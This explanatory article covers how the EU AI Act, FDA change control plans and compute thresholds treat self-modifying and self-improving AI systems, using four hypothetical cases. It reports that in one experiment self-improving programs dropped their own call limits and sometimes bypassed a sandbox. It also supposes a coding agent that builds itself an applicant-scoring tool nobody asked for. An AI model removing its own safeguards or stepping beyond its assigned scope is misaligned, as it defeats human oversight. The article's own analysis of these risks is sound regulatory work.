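# How AI regulation treats self-modifying and self-improving systems, and the gaps it leaves

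## What self-modifying and seed-improver systems are

A self-modifying system is an AI system that changes its own code, weights, architecture or training process. Some are fairly ordinary, such as a medical program that keeps adjusting to new data after a hospital installs it. Others aim at recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI makes better AI, which then makes further improvements. That loop was a thought experiment for decades, but by late 2026 research groups had built working systems that rewrite parts of themselves, and large AI companies were using their models for a growing share of the work of building the next ones.

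Most AI rules assume that a company develops a product, checks it and releases it in finished form, with legal duties attaching at or around the release. This pattern doesn't fit systems that keep changing after release, or models that customers never receive but that are used to build the ones they later do. Whether a rule covers such a system depends a good deal on what the system changes, so the technical distinctions come before the legal ones.

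### The parts of an AI system

A modern AI system is built around a model, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets these weights. A computer runs the model on an example, measures how far the output was from the desired one, shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The architecture is the layout of the function, such as how many layers it has and how they connect. Fine-tuning is further training, usually much shorter, that adapts an existing model to a purpose. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. It exceeds 10^25 for the largest models, and several laws use it as a rough proxy for a model's capability.

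After training, a model's weights normally stay fixed, including while it answers users' questions. Some developers publish the weights so that anyone can download and run the model, which is then called "open-weight". Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model.

Scaffolding is the code around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions without altering its weights. A language model on its own only produces text. Scaffolding can run the commands in that text, return the results to the model and prompt it for the next step. This loop turns the same model into an "agent", which can work on a task for hours.

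### Five things a system may change

People use "self-improving" for all of the following, which differ greatly in cost and in how easily an outsider could notice them.

- A system may change its outputs through memory. It saves notes about earlier work and reads them back later, so that it answers the same question differently in June than in May. The model and the code are the same as before.
- It may change its scaffolding, by rewriting its instructions, adding tools or reorganising the way it calls the model. This needs no training compute.
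- It may change its weights, by training further on new data or on its own successful attempts.
- It may change its architecture or training process. Such a change usually has no effect until somebody, or the system itself, carries out a training run with the new design.
- It may build its successor, a separate model that it designs, trains and tests.

Memory is a borderline case because the definition of a self-modifying system does not strictly cover it. Building a successor is also an odd fit, because the older model stays unchanged and the improvement appears in a new one. A rule about changes to an existing product may therefore not apply, yet this is the kind of self-improvement that the companies are pursuing most seriously and that worries critics most.

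### From "seed AI" to the seed improver

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good observed that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and predicted an "intelligence explosion". In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) connects that passage with today's debate through Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who popularised the term recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky also introduced the concept of "seed AI", a starting system that can improve its own intelligence, including its architecture, so that each version can produce a better one. The seed need not be impressive at first, but it must be able to improve its own ability to improve.

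The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber formalized the idea mathematically in 2003 with the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. Such proofs are almost never available for real software. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a paper on automated algorithm design, no implementation was feasible until capable language-model agents arrived.

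In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023), a "seed improver" is a short program, written by people, that uses a language model to improve other programs and itself. It is far more modest than Yudkowsky's seed.

1. Collect a set of tasks, D. Each task pairs a starting solution s, which is a piece of code, with a utility function u, which gives any solution a score.
2. Write the seed improver, I₀. It asks a language model L for several better versions of s, scores each one with u, and returns the best. In symbols, s′ = I(u, s, L).
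3. Score the improver itself by running it on every task in D and averaging the results: û(I) = (1/|D|) Σ u(I(u, s, L)). Zelikman and colleagues call this average the meta-utility.
4. Give the improver its own source code as the solution to be improved, with the meta-utility as the score. The output is a new improver, I₁ = I₀(û, I₀, L).
5. Repeat with each new improver, Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L), for a preset number of rounds, and keep the last one.

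The method treats the improver's own code like any other code, on the assumption that a program good at improving other programs will also be good at improving itself. This assumption can fail in any round, and the paper acknowledges that a new improver may be worse than the old one and that the damage can then compound.

Self-improvement mostly worked with GPT-4, a leading model of 2023. The main test was a puzzle called learning parity with noise, in which a program must infer a hidden rule from examples, some of them mislabelled. Average performance across five runs rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement. Zelikman and colleagues then took an improver that had gone through four rounds on this puzzle and tested it on five new tasks. It outperformed the seed improver on all five, but the gains varied widely. The score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on 3-SAT, a standard logic problem,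 but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a version of the quadratic assignment problem. With two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and the open-weight Mixtral, average performance fell, and only 12% of the GPT-3.5 runs produced a gain of at least 3%. The method seems to need a model above some level of ability to be useful, and models have improved enormously since 2023.

The system changed only its scaffolding and left the language model unchanged, which is why Zelikman and colleagues wrote that this was "not full recursive self-improvement".

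The seed improver's text at first limited how many calls it could make, but later versions often dropped the limits, with "simplification" as the stated reason. Where nothing outside the program enforced the limits, programs that ignored them scored better, so the loop selected them. The experimenters also added a sandbox, a restricted environment for running untrusted code, and had GPT-4 write 10,000 independent revisions of the seed improver. The code bypassed the sandbox in 0.42% of them. An explicit warning did not help; the rate was 0.46%, which is not a meaningful difference. These rates are small and come from a toy setting, but a system can remove a safeguard that sits in the part it can edit, so inspecting the first version is weak evidence that the tenth still has it.

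### The Darwin Gödel Machine and AlphaEvolve

Two systems from 2025 took the idea out of toy problems, in different directions.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps Schmidhuber's self-rewriting program but replaces the proof with a test. The system begins with one simple coding agent that has tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, it picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent reads the logs of its own failures, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system then tests the modified agent on programming tasks and archives it if it runs and can still edit code. Mediocre agents stay in the archive too, because later improvements may build on them.

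After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better editing tools, ways of handling long inputs and a kind of peer review. Versions of the experiment without self-improvement or without the archive did worse.

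The underlying models were again frozen, as was the outer loop, the code that maintains the archive and chooses which agent goes next. Zhang and colleagues envisage agents that rewrite their own training scripts and train new models, but left this for later because of the cost. Others have since loosened some of the restrictions. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes two systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, in which the procedure for making modifications can itself be modified. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its scaffolding, mainly its tools, while working on a task. Such an agent has no separate development phase after which someone could inspect a final version.

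Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is designed to improve programs that people give it, not to rewrite itself. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the loop: the system keeps a population of candidate programs, a language model alters some of the better ones, and an evaluator, typically supplied by the user, scores the results. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system found a way to speed up a key computation in Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. It also discovered a scheduling rule that recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, and proposed a simplification to a circuit in an upcoming Google AI chip. Because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, it helped to speed up the training of its own successors.

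A 1% saving is far from an intelligence explosion, and the circuit change had to pass verification before it went into the chip design. But by the spring of 2025, the self-improvement loop had been closed in ordinary commercial use. According to an update to the product announcement by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025), AlphaEvolve has been generally available to Google's cloud customers since July 2026.

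### How far AI-led AI research had come by late 2026

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to design, train and test AI models. Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In May 2026 the company reported that Claude had written 80% of the code merged into its software, but writing code is only one part of research, and people were still reviewing the results. A figure from September measures automated research more directly. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reports that Claude was "leading" 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, by which the company meant that Claude could complete most of a given task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt", under human supervision.

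None of this measures how much faster the models improve as a result. The main source on that is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, and its staff spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks had climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the period before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR would not have been surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3. When its staff included models from all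 developers, they got 1.4. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called that judgment substantially uncertain.

Anthropic's public estimate had been slightly lower. In August it wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the company had already passed two. The insider and outsider estimates are therefore close, and the disagreement is about what they imply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, and writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Salvaggio objects that the benchmarks reward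 tasks whose answers a computer can check, and cites an experiment in which AI agents worked on research questions from unpublished conference papers. The agents could build the experimental set-up but did not recognise when an approach had failed and they needed to start over.

METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, so Salvaggio's objection limits how widely the estimate applies more than it refutes it. The figures available in December 2026 do not show whether deciding which problem to work on will remain a human bottleneck for some time.

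Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company, although AI was automating some components of the research while people remained involved. On November 29, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. These statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different things, which they may well do. Kavukcuoglu was speaking of AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Fortune notes that some companies count any feedback from AI into model improvement as recursive self-improvement, while others reserve the term for a fully autonomous loop. Legislators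 who want to use the term in a statute face the same ambiguity.

### Four test cases

Four invented but realistic systems will serve to test each legal concept in turn.

Case A is hospital diagnostic software that retrains itself on data from new patients. The manufacturer tests it, obtains any required approval and sells it to hospitals. The software then keeps adjusting its weights based on each hospital's scans and diagnoses. After a year, two hospitals that bought the same product are running different versions of it, and the manufacturer has tested neither version.

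Case B is a coding agent, sold by subscription, that rewrites its own scaffolding. It runs on another company's model and cannot change that model's weights. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench using frozen models, which suggests how much such an agent could gain without any training.

Case C is an unreleased model that designs and trains its successor inside a large developer. Staff supervise it, but the model chooses the experiments, writes the training code and starts the runs. Nobody outside the company has access to it. This goes further than anything Anthropic or Google has reported, though Anthropic's figures are moving in that direction.

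Case D is a small firm running a self-improving agent on a downloaded open-weight model. The agent rewrites its scaffolding and can also fine-tune the model's weights, because they are stored on the firm's own machines. Little of this requires special resources. For example, Zhang and colleagues published the code of the Darwin Gödel Machine for anyone to use. The developer of the original model may not know that the firm exists.

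Whether a rule covers one of these systems usually turns on an event, a responsible person and a size threshold.

Regulatory duties begin with a triggering event, most often a sale, a first use or a change large enough to count as a new product. Case A starts with an obvious triggering event, followed by a long run of small changes, none of which looks like a trigger. In Case C, there may be no release until the successor goes on sale, and by then the model that built it has finished its work.

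The responsible person is whoever has to carry out the duties. Under the EU's AI Act, this is mainly the "provider", the company that develops a system or model and releases it or puts it into service under its own name. The manufacturer in Case A fits that description reasonably well. In Case D, the responsible person could be the developer of the open-weight model, the author of the agent's code or the firm that combined the two, and each can say the others are responsible.

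The size threshold, usually an amount of training compute and sometimes a company's revenue, keeps the heaviest duties away from small actors. The agent in Case B can become far better at its work without adding to the training compute of its underlying model. The firm in Case D may do very little training of its own while running a model that someone else trained with a great deal of compute, so whether it meets a compute threshold depends on whose compute counts under the law.

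## Systems that change after approval: substantial modification and planned changes

The definition of an AI system in the EU's AI Act covers self-modifying systems. Under Article 3(1), an AI system is a machine-based system that works with some autonomy, infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions, and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". A recital in the Act's preamble describes this adaptiveness as self-learning that lets a system change while in use. Because of the word "may", the definition covers both systems that stay fixed after deployment and systems that modify themselves, so a company can't take its product outside the law by letting it change.

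In *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (2025), Schrepel, a law professor in Amsterdam, nevertheless accuses the EU of treating AI as a static technology. He measured eight EU digital laws against fourteen criteria of adaptivity and found many review clauses and monitoring duties, but little that forces anyone to act on the results. Under the AI Act, for instance, only the Commission can start a revision, and a technological breakthrough allows but does not oblige it to do so. This is a fair criticism of how slowly the law itself can change, but it is less convincing about the systems the law regulates, since the drafters included continued learning in the Act's definition of an AI system and gave it a special rule.

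In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) object that the Act tacitly assumes that a system has clear boundaries at deployment, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that responsibility falls on human actors with distinct roles.

Most of the Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, and a system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. The first covers products, and safety components of products, that need a third-party check under EU safety law. The second covers systems whose intended purpose appears in Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, including employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The self-retraining diagnostic software of Case A qualifies in the first way, because EU medical device law requires an outside body to check most software of this kind. The coding agent of Case B is high-risk only if Annex III lists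 its intended purpose, and Annex III does not list writing software.

### What counts as a substantial modification

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must put it through a conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, data quality, documentation and human oversight. For some products an independent organisation, a "notified body", does the checking. Under Article 3(23), a later change is a substantial modification if all of the following hold:

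- It happens after the system has gone on the market or into service.
- The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
- It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it modifies the intended purpose for which the system passed its assessment.

Article 43(4) then requires a new conformity assessment, even if the system stays with the hospital or company that already uses it. The definition does not depend on who or what made the change, so a change a system makes to itself can count.

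The most detailed analysis of these provisions is Schnurr's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), an issue paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members are regulators, companies and universities. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the project or contributed to it, but bear no responsibility for the paper's contents. Companies that update their software constantly would benefit from a narrow reading of "substantial", and the paper recommends that routine changes normally stay outside the rule. However, readers can check its legal analysis against the Act, and most of that analysis identifies uncertainties that also concern people with no commercial interest in the rule.

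Schnurr traces the concept of substantial modification to EU product safety law. The Commission's "Blue Guide" to that law treats a modified product as new if the change to its performance, purpose or type was not foreseen in the original risk assessment and creates a different hazard or a higher risk. Under the guide, manufacturers need not repeat tests on aspects the change does not affect, and a software update that does not affect compliance counts as maintenance.

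In one of the paper's examples, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The HR department later uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it their attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings of candidates. These changes are probably a substantial modification unless the first assessment anticipated them.

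Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might apply the same system to every job it advertises, or retrain it regularly on the last twelve months of applications, which could shift its accuracy across demographic groups. It might lower the cut-off for the shortlist through the vendor's settings menu, without changing the code or training data. The vendor might replace the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version. Any of these changes could alter who gets an interview, but whether they count as substantial modifications depends a good deal on what the provider documented at the start.

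### The exception for planned learning

Article 43(4) of the Act makes an exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. A change to such a system or its performance is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, at the initial conformity assessment, and described it in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires this description to include the planned changes and the technical means by which the provider will keep the system compliant. Recital 128 adds that the initial assessment must have covered the changes.

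A provider cannot predict every weight a learning system will have in a year, but it can set limits, such as a minimum accuracy, and show how the system will stay within them. Schnurr reads the exception as covering changes within those limits, and notes that a change beyond them could bring new risks and fall under the ordinary rule again.

The Act does not specify how tight the limits must be, which gives providers an incentive to make them loose. Schnurr describes the breadth of the first assessment as a strategic choice, because it determines in advance who will have to pay for reassessments. At the extreme, a plan might state only that the software will keep learning from hospital data. This would describe Case A accurately but place no limits on how the software could change. An assessor should reject such a plan because it could not be checked against the accuracy requirements, but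 no official guidance yet explains how specific a plan must be.

It is also unclear how much self-modification the word "learn" covers. Recital 128 describes learning as automatically adapting how a system carries out its functions. An agent that writes itself a better editing tool arguably does this without changing its weights. The ambiguity may matter less than it seems, because the definition in Article 3(23) excludes changes that the provider foresaw or planned, whether or not they result from learning.

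Systems inside the exception must still satisfy Article 15(4), which requires providers to design learning systems to remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The Act calls these feedback loops. In Case A, a radiologist sees the software's suggestion, is inclined to trust it, and records a diagnosis that later becomes training data. If the software misses a certain kind of tumour and the radiologist agrees, the scan enters the next round of training labelled as healthy, which slightly reinforces the error in the next version.

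Article 15(4) helps with this problem, but it was not written for seed improvers. The programs in Zelikman and colleagues' experiment dropped their own call limits because their score rewarded removing a restraint, not because of biased data. A provider of a high-risk system would have to address that danger under the Act's more general duties on robustness and risk management, which do not mention self-modification.

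### When the rules start to apply

None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation dates from 8 July 2026 and, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, entered into force on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety law. The hospital software of Case A therefore has until August 2028 to comply, and until then only the EU's medical device rules govern it.

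According to the recitals of the European Union's amending regulation, the delay happened because technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up their authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

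The product date has an exception for machinery, which the Omnibus moved into the group of products governed by sector laws, largely outside the AI Act's direct reach (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). The machinery law does at least take self-modifying systems into account, since, as Schnurr points out, it lists safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Medical devices remain directly under the AI Act, but the Omnibus lets the Commission limit particular AI Act requirements where a sector's own law already gives equivalent protection, so the rules for Case A could change again before they apply.

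Article 111(2) also exempts a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date from the high-risk rules unless its design later changes significantly, which a recital equates with a substantial modification. Cuatrecasas notes that the Omnibus clarified that one unit on the market before that date is enough to qualify. A manufacturer that sells self-retraining software in July 2028 might then keep selling the same model outside the high-risk rules for years, as long as the software's own changes never amount to a significant change of design. The substantial modification test also fits these older products badly, because it depends on what the provider planned in the first conformity assessment, and a product from before the deadline has had no assessment under the AI Act.

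Official guidance would help with most of this. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a repost of a Commission announcement, lists guidelines on substantial modification among those due in 2026. In June, Schnurr described them as forthcoming. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported on 24 November that the Commission was consulting on another listed item, a template for assessing effects on fundamental rights. In early December, there was still no sign of the guidelines on substantial modification.

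The Commission already has a model for the AI guidelines in its guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products with a nearly identical definition of substantial modification. Schnurr describes a draft of that guidance, which applied the definition to software updates by asking, for example, whether an update opens a new route of attack. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* announces the final version. Because the guidance sets thresholds for cybersecurity, the AI guidelines could borrow its method of worked examples more easily than its conclusions about particular updates.

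### Predetermined change control plans in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has addressed the same problem for medical software in far more detail. A manufacturer must normally make a new submission to the FDA before changing an authorised device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Applied strictly to software that learns, this rule could require a submission for every retraining. In 2019 the agency suggested approving a set of future changes along with the device. Congress wrote this approach into law in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

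Under section 515C, a manufacturer needs no new submission for a change consistent with a "predetermined change control plan" that the FDA has already authorised. The device must be safe and effective even if the manufacturer never makes any of the planned changes. Many devices reach the US market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If that device has changed under a plan, competitors may compare their product only with the version that the FDA originally authorised. Otherwise, a series of small planned changes could become the baseline for other companies' products without any FDA review.

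The FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, divides a plan into three parts.

1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make. The FDA recommends a limited number of changes, each of which the manufacturer can test, and all of them must keep the device within its intended use.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will carry them out: how it will collect and manage data, when and how it will retrain the model, what tests a new version must pass, and how updates will reach users. If a version fails the tests, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release that version.
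3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, explains how the protocol controls the risks, and considers how the changes affect one another and what they add up to.

The guidance allows for automatic updates. The description must state whether the software will make changes by itself or only after a person reviews them, and whether every copy of the device will receive the same update or each will adapt to its own hospital or patients. On paper, the American system can therefore accommodate Case A, even when hospitals run different versions.

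Experience with plans of this kind is still limited. By 2025 the FDA had authorised more than a thousand AI-enabled devices, but only a small minority had a change control plan, partly because many predate the 2022 law. Most AI devices on the US market also change only when the manufacturer releases an update. The plans have mainly been used to approve scheduled retraining by a company's engineers, and much less often for software that retrains itself in clinical use.

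Under both the EU exception and the American plan, the regulator examines the range of permitted changes once, and the manufacturer may then make changes within that range. The AI Act's technical documentation requirements correspond roughly to the FDA's description and protocol. They include no equivalent of the FDA's question about the combined effect of all the planned changes, although an assessor could raise it under the Act's general duty to manage risks.

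### Case A inside and outside the plan

Suppose the software in Case A looks for lung cancer on scans, and its manufacturer has submitted the same plan in the EU and the United States. For simplicity, suppose also that the EU's high-risk rules already apply. Under the plan, the software may retrain itself every month on each hospital's scans but may change only its weights. Before a new version goes live, it must find at least 92% of the cancers in a fixed set of test scans and clear at least 88% of the healthy scans. It may not perform more than three percentage points worse than the original version for any group of patients. If a new version fails, the old one stays in use.

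| What happens | EU AI Act | FDA |
|---|---|---|
| A new version finds 94% of cancers and meets the other limits | Planned change, so no new conformity assessment | Consistent with the plan, so no new submission |
| A new version finds 89% of cancers, and the test blocks it | The system in use has not changed | The manufacturer records the failure and keeps the old version |
| The test fails to run, and the 89% version goes live | Probably a substantial modification: unplanned, with accuracy affected | Outside the plan: the manufacturer must restore an authorised version or seek authorisation for the new one |
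| The manufacturer adds a feature that detects heart disease | Substantial modification, because the intended purpose has changed | New submission needed |

The two regimes give similar answers, and both answers depend heavily on the automatic test. The product in Case A as first described had no such test and would have trouble under both regimes. Both allow self-retraining, but without test results the manufacturer can't show that any hospital's version is still within the plan.

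The third row also shows a timing problem. With an ordinary product, the manufacturer decides on a change, has it assessed and then releases it. Software that changes itself reverses the order, so the 89% version may have been reading scans for weeks before anyone notices. The AI Act requires providers to correct, disable, withdraw or recall a system once they have reason to think that it no longer complies, but this helps only after someone has noticed the problem. A test before each update protects patients better than the right to a new assessment afterwards, and the FDA's guidance is much more explicit than the AI Act about requiring one.

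Responsibility is fairly easy to assign here. Under Article 25, a hospital that makes a substantial modification takes over the provider's duties. But a hospital that uses the software as instructed can hardly be said to "make" a modification, even though its scans drove the change. The manufacturer designed the learning process and set its limits, so it keeps the duties. A hospital that disabled the test, or fed children's scans into a product for adults, would find it much harder to argue that the duties were still the manufacturer's.

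### Planned changes in connected systems

A planned change can also cause problems in another vendor's product. Schnurr describes a hospital that has bought four AI systems from four vendors and linked them through its clinical information system. The first estimates each patient's risk before surgery. The second uses this risk score when suggesting doses of anaesthetic. The third monitors patients on the ward and uses the score to set its alarm thresholds, which are looser for low-risk patients so that staff aren't overwhelmed by false alarms. The fourth allocates beds, partly based on the third system's warnings.

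The vendor of the risk system now retrains it on more recent patients. The update makes the system more accurate for elderly people and is covered by the vendor's plan, so it is not a substantial modification. But a given score no longer indicates the same level of risk as before. The anaesthesia and alarm systems may receive inputs outside the range their makers validated them for. The alarm system could begin to miss patients who are getting worse, even though nobody has changed it and every vendor has complied with its own plan.

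Schnurr finds it unclear whether such a case involves a substantial modification, where it lies, and who should answer for it. The Act does require a provider's monitoring after release to include, where relevant, an analysis of how its system interacts with other AI systems. It also requires a company that supplies a component for a high-risk system to have a written agreement with that system's provider. In Schnurr's example, however, the hospital connected the products, and the vendors may have no contract with one another. American plans do not solve this either, since each covers one manufacturer's device.

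The problem would be harder if the chain included Case A. The update in Schnurr's example happens on a known date, so a careful vendor could announce it and the other three could retest. Software that retrains itself every month, differently in each hospital, gives them no stable version to test against. As a partial remedy, a regulator could ask under the existing rules that the plan limit how far the distribution of scores may drift, as well as set a minimum accuracy.

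Schnurr also tentatively proposes a way to catch changes that accumulate within a single system. Routine updates would stay outside the substantial modification rule, but the provider would have to check periodically whether a series of small updates amounted to a substantial modification. Schnurr adds that regulators should weigh the extra cost of compliance. Because the project had the backing of large software companies, even a tentative proposal of this kind is some evidence that judging each update in isolation is inadequate.

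### Case B, and changes that nobody made

The coding agent in Case B, which rewrites its own scaffolding, has no high-risk purpose, so its vendor never had to carry out a conformity assessment. Without one, the concept of substantial modification doesn't apply. Schnurr makes this point about general-purpose systems as a class, since the rule compares a changed system with an assessed baseline and they have none. A commercial agent could improve after release as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine did without triggering any of these provisions.

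The analysis changes if the agent drifts into a use listed as high-risk. When a company deliberately builds a recruitment tool on a general-purpose system, Article 25(1)(c) makes that company the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the intended purpose, even if the technology stays the same. Suppose a customer in Case B tells the agent to clear a backlog in the HR department. The agent writes itself a tool that scores job applications, adds the tool to its scaffolding and keeps using it. Ranking applicants is a high-risk purpose, but the vendor sold a coding agent and the customer asked only for the backlog to be cleared.

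Article 25(1) applies to a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party that makes the relevant change. The Act defines these terms as natural or legal persons, public authorities, agencies or other bodies (SpringLex's annotated copy, *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*), so a software agent does not qualify. Schnurr concludes that Article 25(1)(c) is ill-suited to systems "whose effective purpose emerges from their own autonomous behaviour".

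The gap does little harm when a system is already high-risk. Article 25 transfers the provider's duties to anyone else who makes a substantial modification. If the system made the change itself, there is no one to transfer them to, and the most natural reading is that they stay with the original provider. This is why the outcome in Case A is sensible. In Case B, no one had the duties of a high-risk provider to begin with, so by the same reasoning no one has them after the change.

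A regulator could avoid this result in at least two ways. One is to hold the customer responsible, because it set the goal, supplied the applications and used the results. This argument is persuasive if the customer knew what the agent was doing. If it did not know, the same argument would make too many customers responsible. Schnurr warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary users of general-purpose systems into providers of high-risk ones, with the paperwork that follows, because a few employees had asked an assistant to compare CVs.

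The other is to hold the vendor responsible from the start, and the Commission appears to be leaning this way. In May 2026 it opened a consultation on its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). According to datalawgy, in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a provider that presents a system as broadly applicable, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, will be deemed to intend those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing suggests otherwise. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the draft also covers interconnected and agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose.

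If this stays in the final version, a vendor that advertises an agent for any kind of office work would need a conformity assessment before selling it. The assessment would give the agent a baseline, and each time the agent rewrote its scaffolding, someone would have to ask whether the plan covered the change, as with a retraining in Case A. Schnurr's suggested list of changes that can affect compliance already includes agent scaffolding, external tools and revised system prompts. A vendor could write a plan that lets the agent improve its file handling but not build tools that score people. That restriction would be harder to enforce than an accuracy limit, because a tool that sorts files and a tool that sorts applicants can share most of their code.

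A vendor that sells its agent only for programming, and intends no other use, would still have no such assessment. A clear restriction of this kind can also relieve the vendor of a duty under Article 25(2). The original provider must normally give information and technical access to a company that turns its system into a high-risk one, but not if the provider has clearly specified that nobody may make that change. Schnurr notes that the Act leaves open whether the provider must also enforce the restriction with technical safeguards. The difference between a stated restriction and a technical one is decisive for a self-modifying agent, because a contract with the customer does not stop the agent from writing the tool.

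Someone also has to notice the change. Schnurr observes that the Act does not appear to require a third party that modifies a system to notify the original provider, and that a provider with many customers may be unable to monitor what they all do with its product. The vendor in Case B is better placed than most to detect changes, because it sells by subscription and could log every edit the agent makes to itself. The customer might see only that the backlog was gone. As long as the agent does not count as high-risk, these provisions do not require either of them to check the log.

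## When a changed model counts as a new one: compute thresholds

The high-risk rules depend on a system's purpose, so the coding agent in Case B can fall outside them however much it rewrites itself. The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and form part of many systems. These rules apply whatever people use the model for, and they depend largely on training compute. California and New York also use training compute to identify the most powerful models. How these laws treat a model that keeps changing therefore depends largely on which operations they count, and on whether they add together the compute from different rounds and companies.

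### Why laws count operations

A developer can estimate a model's training compute from the plan for the training run, before anyone can test the model's abilities. For many large language models the formula is C ≈ 6 × P × D, where C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the fragments of text that the model trains on. A model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens takes about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula and a hardware-based method, which multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the fraction of that speed in use. Providers may choose any method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%.

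The guidelines date from July 2025, and that version was still on the European Commission's website in May 2026. They do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Its enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

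The Commission uses two compute thresholds. Above the first, 10^23 FLOP, it treats a model as general-purpose if the model can generate language or turn text into images or video. This threshold is only indicative, so a smaller model with unusually broad abilities still qualifies. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech or play chess is not covered by the rules for general-purpose models. Nor is the diagnostic software in Case A, however often it retrains, because it does one narrow job.

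The higher threshold, 10^25 FLOP, comes from the Act itself. Article 51(2) presumes that a model trained with more compute than this has "high-impact capabilities", meaning they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act then classes it as a systemic-risk model. Every provider of a general-purpose model has duties on documentation and copyright, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

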